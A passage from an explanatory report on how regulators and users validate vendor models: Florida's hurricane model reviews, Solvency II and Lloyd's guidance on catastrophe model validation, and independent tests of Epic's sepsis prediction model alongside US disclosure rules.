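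In 2008 RMS tried a more careful method, asking seven scientists to rank 39 statistical models of hurricane activity and using their rankings to weight the models' forecasts. The expected number of major hurricanes fell from 0.90 to 0.80 a year. Roger Pielke, one of the seven, later ranked the 39 models with a random number generator and got nearly the same result. This suggests that the forecast depended mainly on which models RMS had listed and hardly at all on the experts' judgement.

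Florida has since relaxed its position. The 2025 standards let a vendor adjust the historical record for climate change if the vendor justifies the adjustment with current science. The vendor must also show how much the adjustment changes the number of hurricanes reaching Florida.

### What acceptance does not cover

The forecast affected homeowners' prices even though it was kept out of rate filings. Reinsurers could use any model, and at least six were pricing contracts on RMS's new figures by January 2006, before the model was released. Florida's insurers then passed the higher cost of reinsurance on to homeowners. Some insurers also added the forecast's effect to older models themselves. St. John found that State Farm had added a $1.5bn "frequency adjustment" to its potential hurricane losses and so needed more reinsurance, which led to a 47% price increase for its Florida customers.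 Regulators learned of the adjustment about two years later.

The review also covers only residential property in Florida, not offices or factories. It did not cover storm surge until the Commission adopted separate standards for flood models in 2017.

Other states also use the Commission's results. Texas's windstorm insurer, TWIA, bases part of its pricing on four hurricane models. TWIA states in its *Residential Property Rate Level Review* (2026) that it has not directly verified the models' accuracy and has relied on documents from the vendors, including their submissions to Florida. These documents are much better evidence than marketing material. But the Commission checks storm frequencies along the coasts of Florida, Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi, and the claims it examines come from hurricanes that hit Florida, so its acceptance of a model is weak evidence that the model predicts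 wind damage accurately in Galveston.

Even within Florida, a model that accurately predicts statewide losses can be wrong for a particular insurer. Suppose a model's statewide total is exactly right, but its figure is 30% too low for mobile homes, which cause a tenth of the losses, and about 3% too high for all other homes. These errors cancel out statewide, but for an insurer that should expect 80% of its losses to come from mobile homes, the model's total is about 23% too low. The Commission reduces this risk by asking vendors to compare modelled losses with claims for different types of building, but those claims come from other insurers' customers.

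An insurer that discovered the error could not add the missing amount in its rate filing, because the law forbids insurers to adjust an accepted model. It could instead switch to another accepted model, buy more reinsurance or cover fewer mobile homes. The ban prevents insurers from inflating their prices with adjustments like State Farm's, but also from basing their rates on a well-founded estimate of their own risk.

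The arrangement is still a good deal for small insurers. Few could afford to hire a meteorologist, a statistician, a structural engineer, an actuary and a computer scientist to spend days with each vendor, and no vendor would show its code to every customer that asked. Florida pays for this work once, and every insurer in the state can use the result. Each insurer then only has to check its own data and compare the model with its own claims.

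### The state's own model

Because the vendors kept their models secret, some elected officials suspected that the industry could manipulate the models. In 2001 the Legislature commissioned a public alternative, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Public Hurricane Model Online* (2006). A team led by Shahid Hamid at Florida International University built it, and the state unveiled it in 2005. The early version covered only single-family and mobile homes. In 2006 the Florida Office of Insurance Regulation (2006) asked for money to add apartment buildings and condominiums.

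By law, insurers must supply data for the public model on their losses and the homes they cover, as set out in Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.06281*. This is an advantage over vendors, who would have to pay for such data. The Commission gives the public model no special treatment and has accepted it under every edition of the standards since 2006. The Professional Team spent three days examining the latest version in May 2025, and its report is public.

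The state uses the model to check insurers' rate filings, and insurers may use it too. This gives the regulator a second estimate from scientists who do not sell models to the companies whose prices it reviews. If an insurer's expected losses are 40% higher than the public model's, the regulator has good reason to ask why. But the gap alone does not prove the insurer wrong, because both estimates rely on the same short record of severe hurricanes.

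### Why accepted models still disagree

Six models passed under the 2023 standards: the public model and those of Moody's, Verisk, Cotality, Impact Forecasting and Karen Clark's current company. The Commission reviews each model separately and does not require their results to agree.

The Commission's statistical tests allow large differences between models. The random error from simulating too few storms must stay below 2.5% of the estimated loss, but a vendor can reduce that error by simulating more years, without improving the model's assumptions about how often hurricanes strike or how much damage they do. To check those assumptions, the Commission compares the model's average annual loss with an average based on past hurricanes, which is a poor guide. Most years bring little damage and a few bring disaster, so yearly losses might have a standard deviation three times their mean. An average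 over 125 years would then have a standard error of 3 divided by the square root of 125, or about 27% of the mean. A model 25% above the historical average and another 25% below it would both fit the record reasonably well, but the first would give expected losses 67% higher than the second.

Real estimates can differ just as much. The three vendors with accepted models in Florida gave estimates for Hurricane Sandy that ranged from $10bn to $25bn. Sandy is an imperfect comparison because it struck further north and much of the damage came from flooding, which the Commission's review had not covered.

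One response is to use several models. For its 2026 calculations, the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund averaged results from Verisk and Moody's to estimate losses in different scenarios. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026), as filed, would require the fund to average the results of every accepted model when it sets its premiums. Averaging would make the fund less dependent on any one vendor and less exposed to a sudden change in that vendor's next version, but it would also give a poor model that had passed the review as much weight as the best one.

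## European insurers' duty to validate vendor models

The Solvency II Directive of 2009, the European Union's main insurance law, makes each insurer responsible for the vendor models behind its own capital calculation. The EU has no equivalent of the Florida commission that examines a hurricane model once on behalf of every insurer in the state.

### The rule and its scope

Under Solvency II, an insurer has to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. Most insurers calculate this amount with the standard formula, which is the same across the EU. Others ask their national supervisor to approve an internal model, which is their own calculation for some or all of their risks. Insurers heavily exposed to storms or earthquakes usually build the catastrophe part of an internal model on a vendor's software.

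Articles 120 to 125 of the Directive set six tests for an internal model. The insurer must use the model to run its business, not only to calculate its capital. It must be able to justify the methods, data and assumptions. The result must match the 1-in-200 standard. At least once a year, the insurer must examine where its profits and losses came from and show that the model's categories of risk explain them. It must regularly validate the model, partly by comparing results with experience. It must also document how the model works and when it does not work well.

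Under Article 126, reproduced in EIOPA's *External models and data*, using a third party's model or data does not justify exempting an insurer from any of the six tests. An insurer therefore has to defend a damage function that it did not choose and whose code it has never seen. Article 247 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), which fills in the Directive's details, adds that insurers must monitor any limitations of an external model that could stop them from meeting the tests. This duty continues after the supervisor approves the model, because a suitable model may stop being suitable after the vendor's next release or after the insurer starts to cover a new type of building.

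The six tests do not apply to insurers that use the standard formula. Such an insurer may rent the same hurricane model to set premiums and buy reinsurance, and an error in the model could hurt it just as badly. Another part of the Directive still requires it to assess its own risks regularly, but that duty is much looser. The tests cover only models that feed the capital calculation, so a vendor's AI tool for sorting claims would normally fall outside them. EIOPA has dealt with AI in a separate opinion, which the Actuarial Association of Europe discusses in its *AAE Note on EIOPA’s Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025).

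### Confidentiality

In May 2012, EIOPA issued an opinion that insurers could not refuse to answer a supervisor's questions because their contracts protected a vendor's trade secrets. They had to give details of any external model behind their application or risk rejection, according to the trade report *Eiopa warns on use of external data in internal capital models*. A legal summary, Mondaq's *EIOPA report on good practices for disclosure and selling of variable annuities*, adds that supervisors may ask for any further information and must reject an application that provides too little.

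EIOPA supervises insurers, not software companies, so it could press vendors only through their customers. An insurer that could not get the necessary information from its vendor risked losing approval for its internal model, and the vendor then risked losing the insurer as a customer. This pressure works best when many customers need the same information at once, as European insurers did while they prepared for Solvency II. A single insurer asking for a vendor's claims data would have had much less influence. Florida's experts also see the code itself, which a supervisor may never see by questioning an insurer.

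### EIOPA's guidelines on external models

EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/019* (2014) set out more detailed expectations in guidelines that took effect in April 2015. EIOPA addressed the guidelines to national supervisors, who may decline to follow them if they explain why.

Under the guidelines, everyone involved in using an external model should understand the parts relevant to their role in sufficient detail, including the assumptions. For example, an underwriter might need to know which buildings the model handles badly, but not how it simulates seawater.

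The insurer should also validate for itself the parts of the model that matter for its risks. It may draw on the vendor's tests, but it has to allow for the vendor's bias and keep the validation independent. It should assess both the optional features it uses and those it leaves switched off. It should review from time to time its reasons for choosing the model, and make sure that it does not depend too much on one provider. EIOPA does not specify how much dependence is too much, and it does not require a second model.

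A vendor's new version can also count as a change to the insurer's own internal model. Each insurer needs a policy that separates major changes from minor ones, and supervisors must approve the major ones. For example, an insurer might define a major change as one that moves its total capital requirement by more than 20%. If US hurricanes account for a quarter of that total, a new version that raises the hurricane part by 51%, as RMS's 2011 update did to the industry's 1-in-100 loss, would raise the total by only about 13% and be reported as minor. EIOPA therefore asks insurers to use other indicators besides the effect on capital, and to check whether several minor changes add up to a major one.

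During the consultation, insurers objected that treating every parameter update as a model change would overburden them and their supervisors. EIOPA had debated the same question internally, since a model sometimes has thousands of parameters. It kept parameter updates in the guidelines, but only as a "potential source" of change. This was the right decision for catastrophe models, because new storm frequencies, which look like a parameter update, caused most of the 2011 increase.

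### The Lloyd's example: understanding the model

In July 2012 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published a worked example of such a validation for its syndicates, the groups of investors that insure risks there. The example used a real model, version 11 of RMS's US hurricane model, but the insurer and its portfolio were imaginary. Lloyd's warned readers not to treat it as an actual validation of RMS's model, and said that most of the test results were only illustrations.

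Validation has three steps: understand the model, relate it to the portfolio, and recommend how to use it. Lloyd's expected an insurer to decide whether a model represents the insurer's own catastrophe risk well enough, not whether the model is good in general. It also expected the amount of work to match the materiality of the risk, which is high for US hurricanes in the example.

To understand the model, the imaginary insurer begins with RMS's papers, presentations and answers to questions. Lloyd's advises keeping facts apart from opinions in the written record. For example, it is a fact that RMS chose a certain method for storm frequencies, but it is an opinion that the method is too cautious, and the insurer should be able to support that opinion. The insurer also notes that RMS had described its new storm surge model at length but had said little about how much losses would change under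 different assumptions. RMS supplied that analysis in May 2012, 15 months after the release.

The insurer then does its own analysis of public records of storms and sea temperatures. Since 1950, the number of tropical storms in the Atlantic had risen along with sea temperatures, but neither the number of major hurricanes nor the number of hurricanes reaching the United States showed an upward trend. Some of the forecasts behind RMS's medium-term frequencies assumed that landfalls rise in proportion to the number of storms at sea, and the insurer concludes that the data give this assumption little support.

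RMS abandoned the assumption a year later, after its own researchers had reached a similar conclusion. Someone with free data and a spreadsheet could find a weak point in one of the industry's most expensive models. The weakness was known, though. Hurricane scientists who reviewed the medium-term method in early 2012 broadly approved of it but called for more work on the share of storms that reach land. Lloyd's also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from such simple trends.

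Another check compares the model's average annual loss with the average from 111 years of actual storms. The historical average is 73% of the modelled one. RMS attributes this to the record being too short to include the rarest disasters. But when the insurer removes losses rarer than once in 111 years from the model, the historical average is still only 83% of the modelled one, so the missing disasters account for only part of the gap. RMS also points out that when a few huge losses dominate the average, a century of data will usually give a figure that is too low. That is true, but the same argument could be used to defend almost any model that runs somewhat above the record, and the insurer marks the question for further investigation.

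The example also contains a mistake, which shows that validation reports need a second reader too. The insurer estimated that switching from long-term to medium-term frequencies raised the industry's average annual loss by 25% in the old version and 41% in the new one. Lloyd's then says that version 11 with the old increase would give losses about 35% lower. Those figures imply a reduction of only about 11%, since 1.25 divided by 1.41 is 0.89.

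### Relating the model to the portfolio

The imaginary insurer covers shops, offices and many schools directly. It also insures homes and small businesses through agents, and it reinsures American insurers. The same model's results differ between these portfolios. Storm surge adds 8% to the 1-in-100 loss on the direct business but 23% on the business from agents, much of which is near the coast. RMS's industry-wide figure of 12% would have misled an insurer that did only one of these kinds of business.

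The insurer also reruns the model with one option changed at a time. Removing building details such as age and construction has the largest effect. The model produces higher losses without them, so part of an insurer's estimated risk may come from its own poor records. Switching from medium-term to long-term frequencies has the second-largest effect.

Schools receive special attention because RMS had sharply increased their expected damage after Hurricane Ike. Their share of the 1-in-200 loss on the direct business rose from 18% in the old version to 23% in version 11. RMS recommended using its education category for every building on a school site. The insurer instead enters each building by its actual use, so a sports hall counts as an entertainment building and an administrative block as an office. This lowers the schools' share to 19%. Their share of the average annual loss rose from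 14% to 18% in version 11 and falls to 15% when buildings are entered by actual use.

Suppose the 1-in-200 loss was $100m in the old version, with $18m from schools, and the other $82m stays the same, although in practice version 11 would have changed that too. If the schools' share is 23%, their losses have risen to $24.5m, an increase of 36%. If it is 19%, their losses are $19.2m, only 7% above the old figure. The insurer has removed about four-fifths of the increase by describing its buildings differently, without changing RMS's software.

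Whether the new description is more accurate depends on which claims RMS used to build the education category. If the claims came only from classrooms and gyms, it makes sense to enter the office block as an office. But if they came from whole school sites, the category is already an average that includes offices, so taking the sturdier buildings out and leaving the classrooms at that average would make the total too low. RMS's advice to use one category for the whole site suggests that an insurer should at least ask which claims were used, but Lloyd's does not show its imaginary insurer doing so.

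The insurer's main justification is that the new coding brings modelled losses closer to its own past losses. Yet elsewhere in the same validation, it concludes that it cannot simply use past losses to estimate today's. Six of the ten clients that caused its largest losses in Hurricane Rita in 2005 have since left. The seven contracts behind about half of its losses from Hurricane Katrina would now cause less than a quarter, because the insurer has moved away from the beach, raised deductibles and cut back on hotels and casinos. Its schools may have changed less than its casinos, but the example gives no evidence of this. The new coding also lowers the insurer's own estimated risk, which is a good reason to demand more evidence for it.

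Even with an unchanged portfolio, past claims could test the model only for moderate storms, because no recent storm had come close to causing a 1-in-200 loss. For rarer storms, the insurer had to rely on the model's design, and most of its information about that design came from RMS. RMS had commissioned some of the outside research and had an academic review the wind model, but the insurer also got most of what it knew about that work from RMS. EIOPA's later guideline on vendor bias addresses this weakness but does not remove it.

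### Recommending how to use the model

The imaginary insurer recommends adopting version 11 with the medium-term frequencies and storm surge switched on. Its only adjustment is to the schools. It lists several things the model leaves out, including the cost of handling claims and the extra damage when a storm hits buildings that an earlier one has weakened. A committee then considers the recommendation and can challenge it.

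The insurer chose these frequencies even though it had found little support for the assumption behind them. It argues that the uncertainty is large and that holding too much capital is better than holding too little. This is a respectable reason, and it shows that a validation can find a serious weakness and still end in acceptance. But the insurer adds that the change will not materially affect its total capital, because it covers many other kinds of risk. That fits badly with its starting point that US hurricanes are highly material, and the same cautious choice would be more expensive for an insurer that covered only Florida homes.

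The insurer could also have accepted only part of the medium-term increase. Suppose its average annual loss is $50m with long-term frequencies. If medium-term frequencies add 41%, as they did for the industry, the figure becomes $70.5m. If the insurer finds the evidence half convincing, it might add about 20% instead and use $60m. Lloyd's mentions such scaling as a possible later step, after more research. The calculation is simple, but the insurer would have to explain to its supervisor why it chose half and not a quarter.

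### An insurer's own view of risk

An insurer forms its own view of risk through many decisions about how to use a vendor's model. It can change the model's inputs, choose among the vendor's settings, scale the results, or blend them with those of another model. Florida forbids such adjustments in rate filings. Solvency II allows them but requires the insurer to justify them. This lets a good analyst correct an error, but it also gives an insurer more room to argue for lower figures.

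The insurer also has to allow for risks that the model omits. If a hurricane model leaves out the cost of handling claims, and that cost adds 5% to every loss, the insurer can multiply all the results by 1.05, so a 1-in-200 loss of $100m becomes $105m. Floods from heavy rain are harder to add, because they may come in years without a hurricane. If the 1-in-200 flood loss is $20m, adding it to the $100m would usually overstate the combined 1-in-200 loss, since the worst year for floods is unlikely to be the worst year for hurricanes. The insurer needs an estimate of how often the two happen together, which the model does not provide.

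Lloyd's has since turned much of this into explicit requirements. Its April 2025 guidance bars syndicates from automatically adopting a vendor's new view of risk. They must explain their choice of model version, address the risks the model does not cover, and form their own view. Syndicates also complete a Model Completeness Questionnaire. Lloyd's explained the questionnaire's purpose to their heads of exposure management at a briefing recorded in the Lloyd's Market Association's *Replay* (2026).

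If such a rule had existed in 2011, insurers could have cited it to anyone who expected them to switch to version 11 at once. Insurers should not use it as an excuse to keep an old version because its loss estimates are lower. Underwood and Simmons, two specialists at the broker Willis, recommended in their presentation *Economic Capital Model Validation* (2013) checking that an insurer has recorded its reasons, whether it updates a catastrophe model or keeps the older version.

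### Compliance and paperwork

The clearest evidence on how well insurers did this work comes from Britain before Solvency II took effect, when the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's supervisor, was reviewing the internal models that insurers planned to submit. In a May 2012 speech, *Solvency II and the London Market*, the FSA's director of insurance, Julian Adams, complained that some validation policies were so vague that the FSA could take no assurance from them. Several insurers had declared parts of their models immaterial with little or no supporting analysis. One policy had passed through all of its company's committees even though it lacked many necessary elements, including independence between the model's designers and its validators.

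Some insurers with very large catastrophe risks had gone further and claimed that the vendor's catastrophe model was not part of their internal model, so the FSA should not examine it. Adams called this untenable. If the FSA had accepted the claim, the six tests would have applied to the arithmetic around the hurricane losses but not to the losses themselves.

Adams also found that some policies on model changes set their thresholds too high. When the FSA asked what kind of change would count as major, some insurers struggled to think of one. He suggested checking the policies against past events to see whether they would ever take effect, which is a good test for any validation rule.

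Some insurers, though not all, also lacked adequate ways to assess risks like the previous year's Thai floods, which standard models had not covered. Adams did not say how many insurers had each problem, and he was speaking to companies whose preparations were unfinished. Pinsent Masons' *FSA identifies "weaknesses" in insurers' internal Solvency II models* notes that he also praised their "excellent progress". The speech shows that empty validation was common enough for a supervisor to complain about publicly, but not that it was typical.

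Part of the trouble was that nobody had explained the task clearly. Underwood and Simmons found that practitioners were unsure what they had to do and that the literature offered only vague principles. Lloyd's tried to help with its worked example, but several of the example's conclusions leave the key word open. The forecast is "[conservative/optimistic]", for instance, and the insurer is or is not comfortable with RMS's checks. Lloyd's said plainly that the example was not a template, but a hurried analyst could still choose a word from each pair and produce a document that looks like a validation.

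Underwood and Simmons also describe a more careful insurer. Whenever its vendor released a new catastrophe model, the vendor helped it run test data and confirm that the results matched the vendor's own. The insurer also compared the new results with those of the previous version, made sure it could explain every difference, and logged when it installed each version and correction. These checks would have caught a faulty installation and made a version shock much easier to understand. They could not show that the model was right, because a model with a badly wrong damage function would also match the vendor's results.

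In another case, a company misused accurate figures from its model. The model's reports showed how much each business unit contributed to the company's worst losses, and managers used these figures to set prices, which the modelling team had never intended. Small units contributed almost nothing to the worst losses, so their products could become too cheap, and a unit's prices could jump because of a change elsewhere in the company. Asking managers how they used the reports would have revealed the problem, but validating the model's calculations would not have.

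Approved models have continued to worry supervisors. According to the Lloyd's Market Association's *EMWG* (2025), the record of a working group's meeting in September 2025, Lloyd's was reviewing the modelled catastrophe losses of selected syndicates. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which took over insurance supervision from the FSA, was concerned about "model drift", in which approved models gradually stop reflecting a company's risk. The review suggests that neither the original approval nor the syndicates' own validation had been enough to reassure the supervisor, though it does not prove that the models had drifted.

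Insurers may also put some of their validation effort into the wrong areas. Lloyd's has been moving towards partial internal models, which would let syndicates model some risks in detail and use simpler methods for others. The consultancy LCP welcomes this and advises insurers to look first at areas that are hard to explain and validate but need little capital. LCP earns money from such projects, and it expects the change to save time more than capital. Still, its advice assumes that insurers now put a lot of work into validating things that hardly affect the result, which is the opposite of what Lloyd's asked for in 2012.

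## The Epic sepsis model and hospitals' local testing

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. A large hospital can test a vendor's sepsis model within months by comparing its predictions with what happened to thousands of patients, whereas an insurer may have to wait for a rare storm to test its model. Yet hundreds of American hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model before anyone had published an independent test of it.

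### How the model reached hospitals

Epic Systems sells electronic health record software that more than half of US hospitals and health systems use. In 2018 it added a model to the software that estimates each patient's risk of developing sepsis. The software already held the test results, vital signs and drug orders that the model needed, so a hospital could start using it with little extra work. Fierce Healthcare reported that by 2021, 170 customers with hundreds of hospitals were using the model.

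The model was a logistic regression, meaning it multiplied each input by a fixed weight, added up the results and converted the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic set the weights using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The software recalculated each patient's score about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chose the score that would trigger an alert, and Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8.

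Epic told Fierce Healthcare that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and all its inputs, and that a website for customers gave accuracy figures and details of how the model was trained. Outsiders could not see these documents, but the model was still less of a black box than most vendor models. However, hospitals lacked evidence that it worked on their own patients.

### The Michigan test

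Karandeep Singh chaired the University of Michigan health system's machine learning committee. According to Healthcare Innovation, his hospital had licensed Epic's sepsis model, which Epic described as highly accurate, but nobody had independently checked it. Singh and his colleagues did so in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), which compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

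The Michigan study's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which shows how well a model ranks patients by risk. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so a model that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan study found 0.63.

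Nurses cannot work out from the AUC how many alerts to expect. Michigan's hospital sent an alert when a score reached 6. Out of every 1,000 stays, about 66 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 181. Of the flagged stays, 22 involved sepsis and 159 were false alarms. The model missed the other 44 sepsis cases. It therefore caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of its alerts were right (its positive predictive value), so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

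Doctors had already noticed many of the patients whom the model flagged. Of the sepsis patients it flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. They made up 7% of all sepsis cases, though some reports wrongly described them as 7% of the cases that doctors missed. Of the 1,709 sepsis patients the model missed, 60% got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who did not. The patients treated late were the ones the model could have helped most, and it flagged 183 of roughly 870, or 21%.

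### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

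The hospital's operations committee chose the threshold from within Epic's suggested range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of sepsis cases it already missed. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. Epic's point about the 183 patients is stronger, because the model is meant to catch sepsis that doctors overlook. But the hospital would have had to deal with about 38 alerts for each of those patients, and an alert helps only if it comes early enough and someone acts on it.

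Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which linked the model to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A model that ranks patients poorly might still save lives, for example by making staff more alert to sepsis. The Michigan study could not rule this out because it did not measure deaths.

### When a prediction counts as early

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria close to those of federal health agencies. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account by the university's health policy institute, Singh objected that Epic had built its model to predict sepsis that clinicians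 recognised, at the time they recognised it, although "clinicians miss sepsis". He did not accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis.

Either way of timing the onset can make a model look more useful than it is. Suppose a patient meets the clinical criteria at 4 p.m. but the doctor notices only at 8 p.m. An alert at 7 p.m. is an hour early by Epic's definition and three hours late by the clinical one. Suppose another patient's doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2 p.m., two hours before the patient meets the criteria. An alert at 3 p.m. is an hour early by the clinical definition, but the doctor already suspects sepsis. The order may even have caused the alert, because antibiotics were one of the model's inputs.

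In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how the Epic model's AUC changed with the scores they counted, using 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital. When they counted every score up to discharge, including those after sepsis had begun, the AUC was 0.87. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also excluded scores from after a doctor had first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to look for sepsis), it fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

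The strictest of these tests is perhaps too harsh. A doctor who orders a lactate test is suspicious but may not yet have recognised sepsis, so a second opinion might still help. Less information is also available at that stage, and a simple model that the researchers built without using doctors' orders scored only 0.51. Still, the score of Epic's model fell further than theirs, which supports the suspicion that its predictions partly reflected doctors' own decisions.

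Results from other hospitals also varied. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that the Epic model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the single formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own past patients. In a 2025 study of one emergency department, Currey and Tarabichi found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old one.

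In the largest evaluation, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. The new version beat the old one at every site. Its AUCs were only slightly lower, at 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, a comparison that the first version had failed.

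The results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, Michigan would get about 190 alerts per 1,000 encounters, 25 of them for patients with sepsis, compared with about 50 alerts and 11 patients with sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four systems had first trained the model on their own patients, so these results may not apply to a hospital that skips that step.

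The 60% also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, because those scores were unreliable. This meant excluding patients who developed sepsis in that time, who made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. The model therefore gave a usable warning in about 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own past encounters, then recorded the model's scores for more than five months without showing them to staff. The researchers checked the scores against three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition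 used in training, 2.9% of the 198,494 encounters involved sepsis and the AUC was 0.89. Under the other two definitions, the sepsis rates were 1.2% and 2.0%, and the AUCs were 0.94 and 0.85 respectively.

At one plausible threshold, the model caught 82% of cases by the first definition, with a median warning of 3.4 hours, but it flagged a fifth of all encounters and only 11% of its alerts were correct. The researchers concluded that performance did not fall significantly when they counted only scores from before doctors suspected sepsis. Most of their comparisons support this, but by the first definition the AUC fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores after the first lactate test.

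Neither study shows that the new version saves lives. Dutta and colleagues knew of only one study that suggested fewer deaths, and it tested the first version. It compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alerts. Dutta and colleagues considered it prone to bias, partly because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases.

Although the new version of the Epic sepsis model is much harder to read than the old formula, researchers tested it in the same way, by comparing scores with outcomes. They needed patient records and a clear definition of sepsis, but no explanation of the model's trees. In 2021, an editorial published with the Michigan study warned that more complex models might be impossible for hospitals to validate locally, but this has not happened with the Epic model.

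### How many hospitals test

The hospitals in these studies are mostly large and well staffed. For the rest of the country, the best evidence is a 2023 survey of American hospitals. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, *Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed the survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those used models from the company that supplied their records software. Of the hospitals using models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients. So about a quarter of all American hospitals were using predictive models without having reported any such test.

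Only 44% of the users had tested for bias, which here means whether a model works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Good overall accuracy can hide this. A model that catches 60% of sepsis cases might catch 65% in a group with 90% of the cases and only 15% in everyone else. Wong and colleagues checked the revised Epic model's results by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major differences beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group. A hospital with different patients would have to repeat the check.

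Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed their own models. Those that had developed models probably test more because they already employ people who can. The Michigan study had 12 authors, including doctors, nurses, an engineer and several researchers with doctorates. A remote hospital with 25 beds has nobody to do this work and sees too few sepsis cases to get a precise answer quickly.

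The survey probably overstates how much testing hospitals do, because hospitals were reporting on themselves and could answer yes after testing one model out of ten. A 2025 brief from the federal health IT office, then called ASTP, found a similar pattern in data for 2024, when 71% of hospitals used predictive AI. It reported that most hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and bias, but that fewer evaluated all or most of them.

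### The source attributes rule

The same office had tried to help hospitals judge these tools by making software companies disclose more about them. Its certification programme for health records software is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to the National Law Review. From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that included a predictive tool to give users 31 "source attributes", including who developed and funded the tool, its intended use, the data behind it, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. The company also had to manage the tool's risks. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says the aim was to let users decide for themselves whether a tool was fair, valid and safe. The rule did not require hospitals to read the information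 or test anything.

In October 2026 the office, now called ONC again, issued a rule, HTI-5, that ends the requirements to disclose source attributes and manage risks. The change takes effect on 28 December, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and dropped only 14, but it kept its plan to abolish the disclosures.

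ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and for anti-discrimination rules. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some replied that the information was meant for the committees that choose, buy and monitor a hospital's software. These commenters had the better argument, because a committee can use an AUC to decide whether to buy a model and what to test, even if a doctor treating patients can do little with it. ONC's reliance on the FDA is also weak, since many of these tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices.

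### Did disclosure lead hospitals to test?

The two surveys cover 2023 and 2024, and the requirement began in 2025, so neither provides a direct answer. They do show that most users reported some local testing before the law required any source attributes, and that whether users tested was strongly related to their money and staff.

The history of the sepsis model suggests that disclosure alone does little. Epic's customers could read the formula and the accuracy figures from the start, yet hundreds of hospitals used the model for up to three years before the Michigan team published its results. A federally required label would not have warned them either, because an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 was correct by Epic's definition of sepsis and could have reassured a hospital that read it.

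Disclosure was more useful to people who already planned to test the model. If they saw that antibiotics were an input and that Epic dated sepsis from the doctor's intervention, they had good reason to ask how the model performed before the doctor acted. Without those two facts, a hospital might have included every score up to discharge, found an AUC of 0.87 and tested no further.

Many organisations kept using the original model after its failures were published. In August 2025, more than 100 still used it, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after Epic released a better version. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model. Some of those that kept the old model may have tested it and found that it suited them. Others may have lacked the staff to train the new one, which requires a hospital to collect and label its own past cases. That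 work also produces most of what a local test needs, so the new version's design may have encouraged testing more than the disclosures did.

From the end of December, hospitals that want the source attributes will have to ask for them in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises. A large health system can probably insist on this, but small rural hospitals have much less influence over their software suppliers and are also the least likely to have tested the model themselves.

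## Changes to hosted language models after deployment

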